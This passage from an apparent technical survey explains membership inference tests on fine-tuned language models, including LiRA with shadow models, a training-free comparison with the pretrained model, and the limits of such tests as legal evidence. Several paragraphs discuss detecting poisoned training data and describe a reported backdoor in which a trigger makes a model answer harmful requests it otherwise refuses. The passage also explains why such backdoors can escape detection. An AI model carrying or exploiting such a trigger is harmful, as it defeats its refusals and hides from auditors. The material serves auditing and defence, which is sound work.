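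Shadow models are also affordable here, since each one starts from the same pretrained model and needs only the short final stage of training. Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned 64 copies of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters for seven passes on conversations, with each test sequence in half of the copies. They treated each copy in turn as the target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rates were:

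| Version of LiRA | Ordinary text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One average loss per sequence | 8.7% | 95.0% |
| Separate loss for each token, shared variances | 37.0% | 99.7% |
| The same, with correlations between tokens | 31.0% | 99.7% |

An average loss doesn't show which tokens changed. If a model learns only an unusual name in a sentence, the average spreads that change over 128 tokens. Using each token's loss separately kept this information with almost no extra computation. The researchers also pooled the "in" and "out" models to estimate one set of variances, which is more accurate when there are few models. They had expected correlations between tokens to matter most, and modelling these did help in some settings, but the simpler version found more members here.

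The results for random sequences are a useful guide to detecting poison that contains unique gibberish. After seven passes, even the basic version of LiRA found nearly all of these sequences. Ordinary-looking poison with a shared response lacks this unique content, so the first column is a better guide to detecting it. That column may still overstate detection because the test sequences did not reinforce one another.

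Testers can also do without shadow models if they have the pretrained model that the developer started from. It has not seen the fine-tuning data, so it can stand in for an "out" model. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the two models only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, which reveals little. The procedure is:

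1. Find every position where the fine-tuned model's most likely token differs from the actual one.
2. At each of these, subtract the pretrained model's log-probability for the actual token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Add up the increases to get P and the sizes of the decreases to get N.
4. Flag the text if P/N passes a threshold.

Suppose a text has four such positions, with changes of +0.9, +0.6, −0.2 and −0.1. Then P is 1.5, N is 0.3 and the score is 5. The model is still wrong at all four positions, but fine-tuning has mostly pushed it towards the right tokens.

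How well this works depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and cheaper method, freezes them and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, on news articles:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
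| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

When the smallest model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the test was barely better than guessing. An auditor should therefore find out which fine-tuning method the developer used before drawing conclusions from a negative result.

With poisoned data, this shortcut can wrongly flag a triggered document that was not in the training set. The pretrained model was not trained on any of the fine-tuning poison, so the comparison is a form of design B. If the developer trained on the other poisoned documents, the score would reflect the backdoor whether or not the tested document was included. To test one poisoned document, the auditor needs shadow models fine-tuned on the others.

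Poisoning can work without repeated passes over the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for a single pass, so that it refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A developer who makes one pass over a large fine-tuning set can therefore end up with a working backdoor in a model that shows the tester little sign of which samples it was trained on.

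### What can a result prove to a third party?

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) ask whether a membership test could convince a court, not just the auditor who runs it. In the dispute they describe, a prosecutor presents a text and the results of queries to a model, and claims that the developer trained on that text. The developer wants to avoid liability and may have reworded the data before training. A judge, who cannot see the training data, has to decide by comparing the test's score with a fixed threshold.

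For the evidence to hold up, they argue, rewording a text without changing its meaning must not change the verdict. Formally, the scores of a text x and its reworded version T(x) may differ only by less than some small margin ε:

|score(x) − score(T(x))| < ε

A score that lies at least ε from the threshold then leads to the same verdict for both versions.

They tested this by using language models to paraphrase training texts from five sources, such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on either the originals or the paraphrases, and always queried it with the originals. The table gives the range across the five sources for their strongest test, which compares the model's loss with that of another public model.

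| Model fine-tuned on | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrases | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrases without headings, names, numbers or dates | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

Full fine-tuning made membership easier to detect, with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8 even after paraphrasing. Ertan and colleagues argue that a judge still needs a threshold, and that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable. They conclude that a membership test alone cannot settle such a dispute.

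The experiment used no shadow models, so it does not show how LiRA would perform. It also provides only weak evidence that models learned just as much from the paraphrases. That evidence consists partly of scores that other language models gave to the fine-tuned models' answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised those scores only two or three points above the pretrained model's.

Under the strict definition of membership, a model trained on a paraphrase did not train on the original, so a low score for the original is correct. Ertan and colleagues treat the low score as a failure because copyright law protects more than exact wording. If the paraphrase of a poisoned document kept the trigger and the planted response, the model could learn the backdoor while a test on the original document came back negative. If the paraphrase dropped a meaningless trigger phrase, the developer may have removed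 the poison without knowing it.

The accused could also challenge a positive result by arguing that the model trained on a near-copy, that someone planted texts to mislead the test, or that the shadow models do not match the real training process. For a large model, an outsider can hardly rebut the last objection unless the data's owner planted a mark, such as the one in *Winter Soldier*, before publishing the data.

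Ertan and colleagues note that the decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's own admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. An auditor who suspects that a developer trained on a poisoned file may likewise learn more from download logs and dataset records than from the model's outputs.
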